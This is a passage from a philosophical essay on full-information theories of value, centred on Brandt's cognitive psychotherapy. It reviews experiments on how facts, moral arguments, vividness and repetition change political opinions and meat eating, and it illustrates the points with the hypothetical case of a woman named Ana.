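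Any real package will resemble Brandt's list, because nobody can supply undiscovered facts. The wider standards still give us a reason to include researchers' uncertainty, which Brandt's standard does not emphasize. If the answer depends on how much birds actually feel, and not just on what researchers currently believe, Ana should learn how uncertain those researchers are as well as what they think most likely.

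If we then kept only the facts that defenders of rival answers would cite, Ana would still learn how the birds live and die, what one purchase changes, and what is at stake for workers and poor families, but not the colours of the birds' feathers. She would also learn the origins of all three of her judgments, and be reminded of her promise if she had forgotten it. She would probably not learn whether hens can recognize one another, unless someone argued that animals with this ability deserve more consideration.

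## What happens when real people are given more facts and arguments

Researchers can't experiment on an idealized reflector, but they can give real people more facts or arguments and see what changes. Political scientists have also used surveys to estimate what a whole electorate would think if it knew more. Both kinds of study measure the information effect, which is the difference between people's actual views and the views they hold, or probably would hold, when better informed. These effects are large on some questions, so the choice of facts given to an idealized reflector may matter. On other questions they are close to zero, and researchers have often failed to predict which questions would show large effects.

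### Estimating what an informed public would think

Surveys already include some well-informed people, so researchers can study them without having to teach anyone. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this in *Uninformed votes* (1996), using national surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He tested whether voters who know little can use shortcuts, such as a candidate's party, to vote as they would if they knew more, and whether their mistakes cancel out across millions of people.

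He estimated how characteristics such as age, income and religion affected people's votes, and let each effect vary with how informed the person was. Suppose *I* stands for a person's level of information, from 0 for the least informed to 1 for the best informed. The effect of owning a home, for example, is then

effect = *I* × (effect among the best informed) + (1 − *I*) × (effect among the least informed).

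Setting *I* to 1 for everyone estimates how each person would vote if fully informed. Suppose a well-informed homeowner of a certain age and income has a 60% chance of voting Republican, and an ill-informed one with the same characteristics has a 50% chance. The model predicts that information would raise the ill-informed homeowner's chance by ten percentage points.

The average difference Bartels found was also about ten points. Many, but not all, of the individual differences cancelled out. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

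In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels contrasts his method with Samuel Popkin's more optimistic view of shortcuts. Popkin describes President Gerald Ford trying to eat a tamale with the corn husk still on, and suggests that Mexican American voters could use such moments as an easy test of whether a candidate understood them. Bartels doubts that anyone knows whether the test was reliable.

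Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy opinions in surveys from 1988 and 1992. He argued that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, even with a fair sample, because some social groups know much less about politics than others.

These estimates depend on the doubtful assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics differ only in what they know. Of two homeowners with the same age, income and religion, one may follow the news closely because she cares a great deal about equality. The estimates would treat her vote as an effect of her knowledge, although her concern for equality might explain both her vote and her knowledge. Even a survey that recorded more characteristics could not record everything that leads some people to take an interest in politics.

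"Fully informed" also means much less in these studies than it does for philosophers. Researchers usually measure political knowledge with questions such as which party controls Congress, though Bartels relied on interviewers' impressions of how informed each person seemed. At best, the method estimates how people would vote if they knew as much as the best-informed people in the survey, who know far less than Railton's A+.

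In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens argued that general political knowledge was the wrong thing to measure, since someone can name every senator without knowing the fact that bears on a particular policy. He told some respondents, chosen at random, that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid took up less than 1% of the federal budget. The first fact reduced support for spending more on prisons, and the second reduced support for cutting aid. This random assignment meant that Gilens did not have to assume that informed and uninformed people were otherwise alike.

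### Experiments that supply facts

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) ran a much more elaborate experiment of this kind in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* They recruited about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each $1.50 for a survey of about fifteen minutes. Half of them received information about inequality and taxes before answering questions about policy.

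Much of the information was personal. Respondents entered their household income and saw what share of households earned more, and what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They also saw a chart showing that the economy had grown more slowly in periods when top tax rates were low, and read that the estate tax, which the government charges on property left at death, affected only the largest 0.1% of estates.

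The researchers chose material that they expected to change people's minds. The chart showed only a correlation, and the calculation of lost income did not account for the possibility that sharing growth more equally would have made growth slower. The experiment therefore tests whether information can change opinions about redistribution at all, and is less suited to showing what people would think after a balanced education.

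| Opinion | Without the information | Change with it | Change as a share of the gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased | 74% | +12 points | 54% |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points | 36% |
| Raise taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points | 11% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points | 10% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points | 204% |

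The last column compares each change with the gap between self-described liberals and conservatives who had not seen the information. Opinions about inequality moved by a third to a half of that gap, and opinions about most policies by about a tenth. The average tax rate respondents wanted for the richest 1% rose by less than one percentage point, from about 30%.

The estate tax was the exception. Most respondents had badly overestimated how many people paid it, and support for raising it tripled when they learned the true figure. The effect was almost unchanged a month later. Part of it came from the presentation, because when Kuziemko and colleagues removed the emotional content, support rose by half instead of more than doubling.

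The sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the country. Of the people assigned to receive the information, 20% left before the end, perhaps because their survey was longer, compared with 9% of the others. Those who finished were similar in both groups on nearly every characteristic the researchers checked, including how they had voted.

Information about immigration has had weaker effects. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, studied the tendency of many Americans to overestimate the number of immigrants. John Sides, writing for Good Authority, reports that Americans in one study put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. People who overestimate the number may feel threatened by immigrants, and might feel less threatened if they knew the true number.

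In seven experiments over eleven years, the researchers told some people the true number and then asked for their views on immigration. They usually presented the number as a news story about a census estimate and asked whether people had heard it. People took in the number, but their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change. In one experiment, their estimates fell by six points if they had only read the number, and by eleven if they had guessed it first.

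A single experiment could easily have misled the researchers. A 2016 preprint by Hopkins and colleagues reports answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the government should admit far fewer immigrants. In 2006, people who guessed and then read the true number averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for people who only guessed, so the correction seemed to increase opposition to immigration. In 2008, people who read the number averaged 3.53, compared with 3.83 for guessers, so the information seemed to reduce opposition. Both differences passed or just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

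To find out whether people resented being corrected, the researchers ran two larger experiments in 2010 with 1,863 respondents. Some people guessed the number and were then corrected, and others simply read it. Neither approach had a clear effect. People who had overestimated the most did not respond differently from others, and in another experiment, telling people about their own neighbourhood made no difference. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may oppose immigration for other reasons and then guess a number that fits their opposition.

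Other facts about immigrants have sometimes changed opinions. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020), half of the participants learned the correct answers to five questions about immigrants' numbers, unemployment and imprisonment. They became more supportive of legal immigrants. Kustov and Landgrave argued in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views* (2023) that earlier corrections had failed because the facts were not relevant enough. They told Americans how hard it is to immigrate legally, and support for more open policies rose.

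Even relevant facts can fail to change attitudes, though. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. Opponents of immigration often cite welfare, so the correction should have mattered to them, but it had little effect on their attitudes. The paper's subtitle mentions "shifting goalposts", which means replacing one reason for a view with another when the first is lost.

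### Why beliefs move more than policy views

Changing people's beliefs about a policy problem usually changes their view of the policy by much less. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues combined experiments in which people read evidence about whether a policy works. In 35 comparisons with about 31,000 participants, evidence that a policy was effective raised support for it by 0.11 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 54th.

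One explanation is that people's views on a policy depend on many things besides the belief that changed. Someone may think inequality is a serious problem and still oppose higher taxes because she thinks they discourage work or that people are entitled to what they earn. If concern about inequality made up a quarter of her view, even a large change in that concern would shift her view only slightly. The figures of Kuziemko and colleagues roughly fit this explanation. Relative to the political gap, opinions on taxes and the minimum wage moved between a quarter and a third as far as concern about inequality did. But the experiment did not measure how much each belief contributed to people's policy views.

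Distrust can also keep a new belief from affecting someone's policy views. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors, and learning about inequality made people trust the government even less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked some respondents about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. These questions lowered trust in government and support for most programmes to help the poor, but didn't change people's views of inequality.

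Some people may not see how a policy relates to a problem that worries them. Another follow-up asked respondents to consider how a family at the poverty line gets by. This increased their concern but hardly changed their views on policy. When the researchers also showed how much such a family receives from food stamps and the minimum wage, support rose for the minimum wage and most of the other programmes. For Ana, this would mean that learning how the birds live may do little unless she also learns what her purchases change.

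Facts have more influence when they show people how to get something they already want. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy research, and they changed their beliefs when they received the results. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities about ten percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Much like Lonnie, who only needed to learn which drink would help, the mayors did not need to change their values, because they already wanted people to pay their taxes.

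The estate tax result may have a similar explanation. Many people who opposed the tax probably did so because they thought families like theirs paid it, so they had little reason left to oppose it once they knew who did. Most people who opposed immigration apparently did not base their opposition on the number of immigrants. Anyone applying the correction rule may therefore be unable to tell in advance which false beliefs a person's judgment depends on. The person may not know either, since people can sincerely give a reason for a judgment they would still hold without it.

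For this reason, it helps to measure beliefs as well as opinions. If Ana's view of chicken stays the same, it matters whether she disbelieved the figures or believed them and thought they made no difference. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) gives advice on measuring beliefs and how they change when people receive information. It also discusses experimenter demand effects, which occur when participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read about poverty can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear.

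### Justice Marshall's prediction

Philosophers rarely make testable claims about what informed people would think, but Justice Thurgood Marshall made one in *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Marshall held that whether a punishment was unacceptable to the public depended on whether people who were fully informed about its purposes and drawbacks would accept it, so an opinion poll could not settle the question.

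Justice Thurgood Marshall thought that most Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty, and that an average citizen who knew all the available facts would find it "shocking to his conscience and sense of justice". These facts included evidence that executions deter murder no better than life imprisonment, that courts impose them unequally, and that innocent people have been sentenced to death. Marshall's standard is close to Brandt's, since it requires only facts that people could collect.

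Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar published a test of the claim in 1976. They gave fewer than two hundred residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, essays about the death penalty and compared their opinions before and after reading. Support fell among people who read about the death penalty, but it fell less among those who believed strongly in retribution.

This difference makes sense because a person who thinks that murderers deserve to die may have no false beliefs about deterrence, so evidence about deterrence gives them little reason to change their mind. Marshall's answer was that retribution for its own sake is not a legitimate purpose of punishment, but that is a moral claim, which people do not learn by learning the facts.

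The criminologist Robert Bohm tested the prediction with much more information, in semester-long university courses on the death penalty. His students' support for the death penalty fell during the courses, but when Bohm and his colleagues surveyed former students two or three years later, their opinions had returned almost to where they started.

The students' return to their earlier opinions is hard to interpret. If they had forgotten what they learned, the opinions they held at the end of the course were the better-informed ones, and Marshall's prediction looks partly right. But if they remembered the facts and had only been influenced for a while by their teacher and classmates, their later opinions would be a better guide to what they thought of the facts. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to know how much the students still remembered and why their opinions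 changed back.

The students also differed from Marshall's average citizen because they had chosen to spend a semester on the subject. A defender of Marshall could reply that even these students had not learned everything. That reply would protect the prediction from almost any result, but then nobody could use the prediction to decide whether the death penalty is acceptable.

### Moral arguments

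Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the effect of moral arguments on a question very close to Ana's. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they divided 1,332 students in large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read and discussed a philosophical article in favour of vegetarianism, with an optional video, and the other studied charitable giving.

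Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

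A later study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, gave similar results. About 730 students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for fifty minutes. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Half the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms, but the film made no detectable difference to their opinions.

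Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that factory farms cause animals a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. The principle resembles one that Ana already accepts, so the argument mainly applies it to a case she has not connected with it. Because the argument includes facts about farms, it is hard to say whether the students responded to the facts, to the reasoning or to talking about it with one another, and Schwitzgebel and his colleagues leave this open.

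Students in both studies read only one side of the debate. Someone who also read the other side might change less. The receipts cover only what students bought on campus with their university cards, not what they ate at home.

Researchers can also measure the effect of moral arguments by looking at donations to charity. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (2020), Matthew Lindauer and colleagues used Singer's argument that if we should save a child drowning in a shallow pond, we should also help distant strangers who are dying of poverty. They added an explanation of why evolution might have led people to care more about those nearby, to make readers doubt that this preference is justified. The argument increased donations about as much as a picture of a child in need, and using both did not work significantly better than using either alone.

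As with the origins of Ana's judgments, an even-handed version would add that evolution may also explain why people want to save a drowning child.

Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey had earlier struggled to find any written argument that increased giving, so they held a contest for one. They tested the most promising submissions on participants who could give away part of a possible $10 bonus. Readers of the winning argument, by Lindauer and Singer, gave about 50% more than people who read an unrelated passage. The contest shows that a short argument can affect what people do with money. But it selected an argument for increasing giving, and an unsound argument can do that too. Someone who chose the arguments for Ana's package this way would learn how to persuade her but very little about what she ought to think.

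### Whether opposing evidence drives people apart

If people used every new fact to defend what they already thought, two people given the same information could end up further apart. The classic evidence for this comes from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They had 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, read about two studies of whether it deters murder. One study seemed to show that it does, and the other that it does not.

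The researchers had invented both studies and switched the methods, so some students read that a given method supported deterrence and others read that it did not. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and criticized the same method when it gave the other result. This tendency is called biased assimilation. Supporters then reported that they favoured the death penalty more, and opponents that they favoured it less.

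These reports are weak evidence of polarization. The students said how much they thought their views had changed, and people may be bad at judging this. The experiment also had no comparison group of students who had read nothing.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock addressed both problems in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which reports three much larger experiments about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They compared people who had randomly received different evidence. On the whole, people's views moved in the direction of the evidence they read, including the views of those who initially opposed it. Guess and Coppock found no sign that the evidence pushed anyone the other way.

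Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reached a similar result about false beliefs in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and no correction made people hold the false belief more firmly. Researchers have also had some success correcting beliefs closely tied to political identity. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) contrasts earlier researchers' doubts that facts could overcome people's political motives with a growing number of studies in which they do. Its title suggests that it adds another example of facts changing such beliefs.

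People can show biased assimilation and still move towards the evidence. A supporter of the death penalty can find fault with a study against it and still become slightly less sure. It can also be reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely, because someone with good reasons for a belief should suspect that a single study against it contains a mistake. The students' error was to judge a method sound or flawed depending on its result, but even this could be partly justified if they had strong independent evidence about deterrence.

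People may still disagree even if new information doesn't polarize them. Suppose one person is 70% confident that the death penalty deters murder and another is 30% confident. If the same study lowers both figures by five points, they are still forty points apart. These experiments give some hope that better information would move people in the same direction, but no reason to expect it to produce the agreement Yudkowsky's proposal depends on.

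### From real people to an idealized reflector

Complete information could have a large effect on people's views even if the facts given in fifteen-minute surveys have small ones. Facts can have an effect together that they lack separately, as with respondents who changed their views on policy only after learning about both poverty and food stamps. Adding up the effects of individual facts could also overestimate the total, since each new fact may matter less than the one before. Extrapolating from a few facts to all of them is as large a step as the one Railton worried about.

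Experimental results also reflect failings that theorists want to remove or would not expect in a well-run process of reflection. Real people forget and skim, which probably makes the effects of information look too small. They may also try to please a teacher or researcher, which makes the effects look too large.

Distrust of government is harder to classify. If politicians are more honest than people think, a fully informed reflector would lose this distrust and might support more redistribution. If people are right about politicians, the reflector would keep it, and the small effects of information on policy views would be partly what we should expect from idealization.

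Researchers also can't observe the same person with and without the information at the same moment, so they compare groups. An average effect of zero might mean that nobody changed or that people changed in opposite directions. Full-information theories are about individuals, and a group's average reaction is weak evidence of how one person would react.

A change of view is also not necessarily an improvement. The receipts show that students bought less meat, but not whether they were right to do so.

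The experiments are more useful for challenging confident claims about what people would think if they knew more. Suppose someone says that Ana's informed self would certainly stop buying chicken. In the second class study, 63% of students did not initially agree that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, and 17% of all students came to agree. If nobody moved in the other direction, about one in four of the students who had not agreed at first changed their minds. The students had read one article on one side and discussed it for less than an hour. Nobody has tested what those who weren't persuaded would think after a year of reading both sides, and Ana might be like them.

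## Making facts vivid and repeating them

In the immigration experiments, people who learned the true number of immigrants mostly took it in and kept their opinions. Perhaps the number had nothing to do with their reasons, or perhaps they took it in without giving it much thought and would have changed their minds if they had dwelt on it. Brandt designed cognitive psychotherapy, which he set out in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), for people who would change their minds if they dwelt on the facts.

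### Brandt's procedure

The first step is to pick out a desire or an aversion. Brandt was interested in things people want for their own sake. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a desire is of this kind if it would persist when the person put the likely consequences of getting the thing out of mind. Someone who wants a job only for the salary would stop wanting it if they ignored the salary. Information can clearly change a desire like that one. Brandt made the more ambitious claim that information can also change what people want for its own sake.

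The second step is to gather the facts that are available, in Brandt's restricted sense, and relevant. He counted a fact as relevant to a desire if being aware of it would change how attractive the desired thing seems. By this definition, the fact about the bacteria in Ana's mouth was relevant.

In the third step the person thinks about these facts repeatedly, in an "ideally vivid" way and "at an appropriate time". For Brandt, a vivid thought is clear and detailed, and the person has no doubt that it is true. He also wanted each relevant fact to get equal attention. Timing matters because a fact can change a desire only if the person thinks of it together with the thing desired. For example, a smoker who thinks about lung disease in the bath may not weaken the craving he gets with his morning coffee.

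For Brandt, a desire is irrational if it fades when the facts are made vivid and repeated. A rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Adrian Piper writes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt had two grades of rationality. An objectively rational choice uses all the relevant information available, while a subjectively rational one uses only the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports.

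Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* illustrates the procedure with a twenty-year-old who wants to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far off to worry her. Brandt would have her repeatedly picture the diagnosis, the breathlessness and the fear in detail while thinking about the cigarette. If she then stopped wanting it, he would call the desire irrational. Piper thinks this is a problem for Brandt, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. The young woman does not yet care about being sixty, so if the facts alone can remove her wish to smoke, they seem to change what she does without another desire.

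Brandt meant this test to apply to more than smokers. He proposed that philosophers replace the word "good" with "rationally desired", and claimed that they would lose nothing important by doing so.

### Where desires come from

Brandt based his confidence in the method on psychologists' work on conditioning. On this theory, people come to want or fear things that have occurred together with pleasure or pain. A boy bitten by a dog becomes afraid of that dog, and then of other dogs because they resemble it. The fear can fade if he meets enough friendly dogs or learns to tell the dangerous ones from the rest. Brandt added that a vivid thought can have some of the same effect as a real encounter. If the boy repeatedly pictures ordinary dogs behaving as they usually do, his association of dogs with pain should weaken.

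Piper describes the therapy as an attempt to undo odd associations from childhood. Brandt expected four kinds of desire to be vulnerable to it. Some desires depend on false beliefs. Others come from parents, friends or advertisers rather than from experience of the thing itself, as when a child learns to look down on a trade that nobody in the family has practised. A third kind comes from generalizing from untypical examples, as the boy's fear did. The last comes from going without something early in life, which can lead a rich adult to hoard money.

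At least two of Ana's judgments look vulnerable on this list. Her low ranking of animals came from her family, and her rule against causing suffering came from a childhood story. Neither source involved much experience, so Brandt's theory doesn't guarantee that the therapy would weaken the ranking and leave the rule intact.

Brandt saw that his theory might count some harmless attachments as irrational. People like Christmas carols partly because they first heard them while opening presents, and love their mothers partly because their mothers fed them. Someone might dwell on these origins until the feeling went away. Brandt answered that a liking is irrational only if it would actually fade, and most people's love for their mothers presumably would not. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can work out which desires are rational from the theory alone. Someone has to run the therapy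 or predict its result. *Why being "rational" may not be so hot*, an online reply to Brandt, objects that nobody is free of faulty conditioning, so nobody knows for certain which desires would pass the test.

### Why Brandt thought the method free of values

Brandt excluded from the procedure anything that might introduce someone's values. Sennett lists the exclusions as the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings, such as relaxation. Ana may read that a bird was conscious when its throat was cut, but not that this was cruel, and nobody may praise her for being upset. The person running the therapy never has to say which desires ought to disappear. In principle, an animal charity and a poultry trade association could agree on the facts, run the same therapy and accept the result.

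Because the test is neutral in this way, any desire that facts cannot shift passes it. Brandt acknowledged that some desires become so fixed in early life that nothing would extinguish them, and he counted them as rational. Sennett applies this to a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and to an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job and still drinks. If reflection does not change their desires, both are rational by Brandt's definition. The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested using stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken, but then someone would have to decide which ones those are, and Brandt had designed the procedure to avoid that decision.

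Sennett has a better repair. Brandt divides all desires into rational and irrational without arguing that there are only two classes. Sennett would instead call a desire irrational if reflection weakens it, rational if reflection creates or strengthens it, and neither if reflection makes no difference. The alcoholic's craving would then rightly fall into the third class. This matters for anyone who bases moral conclusions on what an idealized reflector desires, because a desire that merely survived reflection would no longer count as supported by the facts.

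### The same facts in different forms

Brandt's definition assumes that there is one ideally vivid way to represent a fact. Velleman (1988) objects that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different ways can produce different desires. Words, pictures and diagrams can all represent the facts, and the facts do not determine which to use.

People can choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In an experiment published in 1982, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 people die during or soon after surgery and none during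 radiation. In the version that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported, 18% chose radiation when they read about survivors and 44% when they read about deaths.

A defender of Brandt can require the person to see every form of the facts and count only the desires that persist through all of them. This works well for the cancer figures. A patient who has seen both tables can work out that they are equivalent, and her choice will not be due to having seen only one of them. It works less well when the forms convey different information. A photograph of a shed shows details that a table omits, while the table covers thousands of sheds the photographer never visited. If Ana's desire to eat chicken survives seeing the table but not the photograph, we learn only that the test gives no verdict in her case.

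Another reply adopts Sobel's reason for idealizing, which is to help people grasp their options accurately. On this view, the ideal representation of an option is the most accurate one, and vividness helps only to the extent that it adds accuracy. This gives Brandt a reason to prefer some ways of presenting the facts to others, but it moves him away from his original test, in which we only observe how the facts affect the desire.

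### True facts that distort

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), raised cases in which vivid attention to true facts makes a person's desires worse. An honest civil servant refuses bribes without much effort, but would start taking them if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. A dinner guest who vividly imagined what was happening inside the other guests' digestive systems might never want to eat in company again. It would be odd to conclude from these cases that it is irrational to refuse bribes or to eat with others.

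Brandt's best answer to the first case is that the civil servant has vividly pictured only some of the facts. If the holiday and the new car are vivid, then the trial should be too, and so should the family who lost their house because the other side paid more. If he gave each fact equal attention, he might well stay honest, but he might not, since his own pleasures may be easier for him to picture. In that case Brandt would have to say that taking bribes was rational for this man. He could reply that his account describes what a person wants when fully aware of the facts, and doesn't guarantee that everyone would be decent.

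Balance may not help with the dinner, because the guests' intestines are really there and someone who pictures the wine and conversation just as clearly may still feel sick. Sobel's purpose gives a better answer. Going to dinner does not involve perceiving anybody's intestines, so picturing them gives a less accurate idea of what the evening would be like. This answer does not excuse Ana from thinking about the slaughterhouse. The dinner guest is asking only what the evening would be like for him, but Ana is asking partly about what happens to someone else, so what happens in the slaughterhouse is relevant whether or not it affects what she tastes.

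### When repetition teaches nothing

Loeb thinks that full-information theories appeal to two intuitions. The first is that a person's good must be something that could motivate them, and the second is that people who know more are in a better position to judge. He argues that no single theory satisfies both.

His objection to Brandt is that the way facts are presented changes desires without teaching anything. When a person pictures the same hospital ward for the fortieth time, she knows no more about lung cancer than she did after the thirty-ninth. If she then loses her desire for a cigarette, something other than information has removed it. Sennett similarly objects that Brandt is inconsistent. Brandt excludes relaxation because it isn't a matter of facts or logic, but neither are vividness, repetition and good timing. Some of the therapies that impressed Brandt combined facts with relaxation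 or hypnosis, on the theory that a relaxed mind is more receptive, so their success does not show what the facts would have done alone.

In 2007 Richard Longmore and Michael Worrell reviewed studies that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with versions that left out challenging patients' thoughts, and found little evidence that the challenging added anything. Their review makes the success of therapy weaker evidence for the power of facts. However, patients in therapy differ from people reflecting on their values, and a part that adds nothing to a full treatment might still work by itself.

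However, vivid presentation sometimes teaches people something. As in Sobel's pineapple example, a smoker who has sat with a dying relative knows something that the warning on the packet left out. Repetition can also help people who were distracted the first time or have since forgotten. We could therefore allow both while the person is still learning, and stop when she can recall the facts, explain them and answer new questions about them. This limit is a problem for Brandt's theory of conditioning, since old associations may take many more repetitions to fade than anyone needs to understand the facts.

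Sennett raises another doubt that this limit does not remove. Drugs, rewards and psychoanalysis also change desires. A psychologist who saw rewards change a desire could conclude that desires are conditioned habits, with as much justification as Brandt had for concluding that they respond to facts. We can say that evidence is the normal influence on beliefs and that drugs change beliefs by disrupting that influence, but nobody has shown that facts play the same role for desires.

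### The person as a patient

Connie Rosati's *Brandt's Notion of Therapeutic Agency* (2000) criticizes Brandt's picture of the person who undergoes the therapy. We usually think of people who reflect as weighing considerations and making up their minds. In Brandt's procedure, the person attends to the facts and then finds out whether she still has the desire after the facts have acted on it. If cigarettes stop appealing to her, she has not decided that smoking is a bad idea, just as someone who loses a taste for oysters after food poisoning has not decided against eating them.

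Piper makes the related objection that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. In her view, he has at most found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. A person might still have good reason to give up a healthy desire.

The best reply is that Brandt was proposing a standard, not a routine for people to follow, and that a person can use this standard actively. She can choose to undergo the test because she wants her desires to withstand the truth, and afterwards she can ask whether the result makes sense to her. The young woman who has pictured the ward may well be able to say why she no longer wants to smoke, in which case the change looks like ordinary learning. Otherwise the original worry returns, and we should be slower to treat the change as her considered view. For moral questions I would add a condition that Brandt would have resisted, which is that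 the fading of a desire should count as evidence for her to consider and not as the answer.

### What experiments find about vividness

The best-known evidence that vivid cases influence people comes from charity. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars for a survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. In one of the experiments, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43. The last group gave less than the first despite having more information, which suggests that adding relevant information does not always bring out people's informed wishes more strongly.

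Later work found the effect to be small or absent. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. Maier and colleagues then repeated part of the 2007 work with about a thousand participants and found no difference in effect between Rokia's story and the statistics. Her story may still move some people in some settings, but giving Ana the story of one hen would probably not have a large effect.

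Vivid cases can mislead people. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett (1980) showed students a videotaped interview with a man they believed was a prison guard, who seemed either humane or brutal. They told some students that he was typical of guards and others that he was very unusual. The interview changed both groups' opinions of guards in general by about the same amount, so the students who knew he was unusual mostly did not take that into account.

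Picturing an event also affects people differently from describing it. Emily Holmes and Andrew Mathews (2005) had volunteers listen to accounts of unpleasant events, and those who imagined the events became more anxious than those who focused on the meaning of the words. The effect seems to extend to pleasant events. Good Medicine's *He who has a Why? in life can tolerate almost any How?*, a clinician's blog post about a talk by Holmes, reports that putting a happy experience into words, as an observer would, can take away the pleasure of it. If so, Velleman's problem is a practical one, since choosing between words and images already sways the person's feelings one way or the other.

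### What experiments find about repetition

Brandt was right that repeated confrontation can remove a fear. Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues (2008) combined 33 randomized trials of treatments for phobias, most of which involved repeated contact with the feared thing. Patients given this type of treatment did better than untreated patients by about one standard deviation, so the average treated patient did better than roughly 85% of untreated ones. For a harmless spider, this is what Brandt hoped for, because the patient's fear comes to match the danger.

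But people also get used to things that ought to disturb them. Troy Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that people who had seen an upsetting or funny image many times reacted to it less, and then underestimated how strongly it would affect someone seeing it for the first time. If a person watched slaughter footage every day until it no longer bothered her, her aversion would fail Brandt's test. Yet the birds' experience would be the same on the last day as on the first, so her loss of aversion would not show that what happens to them doesn't matter.

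Repetition also changes beliefs and likings. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, and a 2010 review by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found that people also come to like things, such as unfamiliar shapes, merely from seeing them repeatedly, with an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Later work suggests that liking rises and then falls with more repetition. These changes occur without people learning anything about the statement or the shape, which supports Loeb's suspicion that a fortieth showing does something other than inform.

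### Footage of farmed animals

Studies of films about farms bear on Ana's case. The film in the second class study had no detectable effect, but those students had already read Rachels's article. Maya Mathur and colleagues (2021) showed a short documentary to some of about 650 people. Twelve days later, those who had seen it reported eating about as much meat and other animal products as those who had not.

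Reviews that include weaker measures report more encouraging results. Mathur and colleagues also combined 100 studies of appeals to animal welfare, with nearly 25,000 participants, and found that recipients were about 22% more likely to report eating or buying less meat, or intending to. Many of these studies questioned people straight after the appeal, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Seth Green and colleagues (2025) included only randomized studies that measured consumption at least a day after the treatment began, with around 87,000 participants. They found a pooled average effect of 0.07 standard deviations across all types of appeal.

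These results count against assuming that anyone who really saw the inside of a poultry shed would stop eating chicken. They don't show that vivid facts about farms are irrelevant to what people value, because habit, price and the people they eat with also affect what they eat, and an idealized reflector would be free of some of those pressures.

### Ana watches the video

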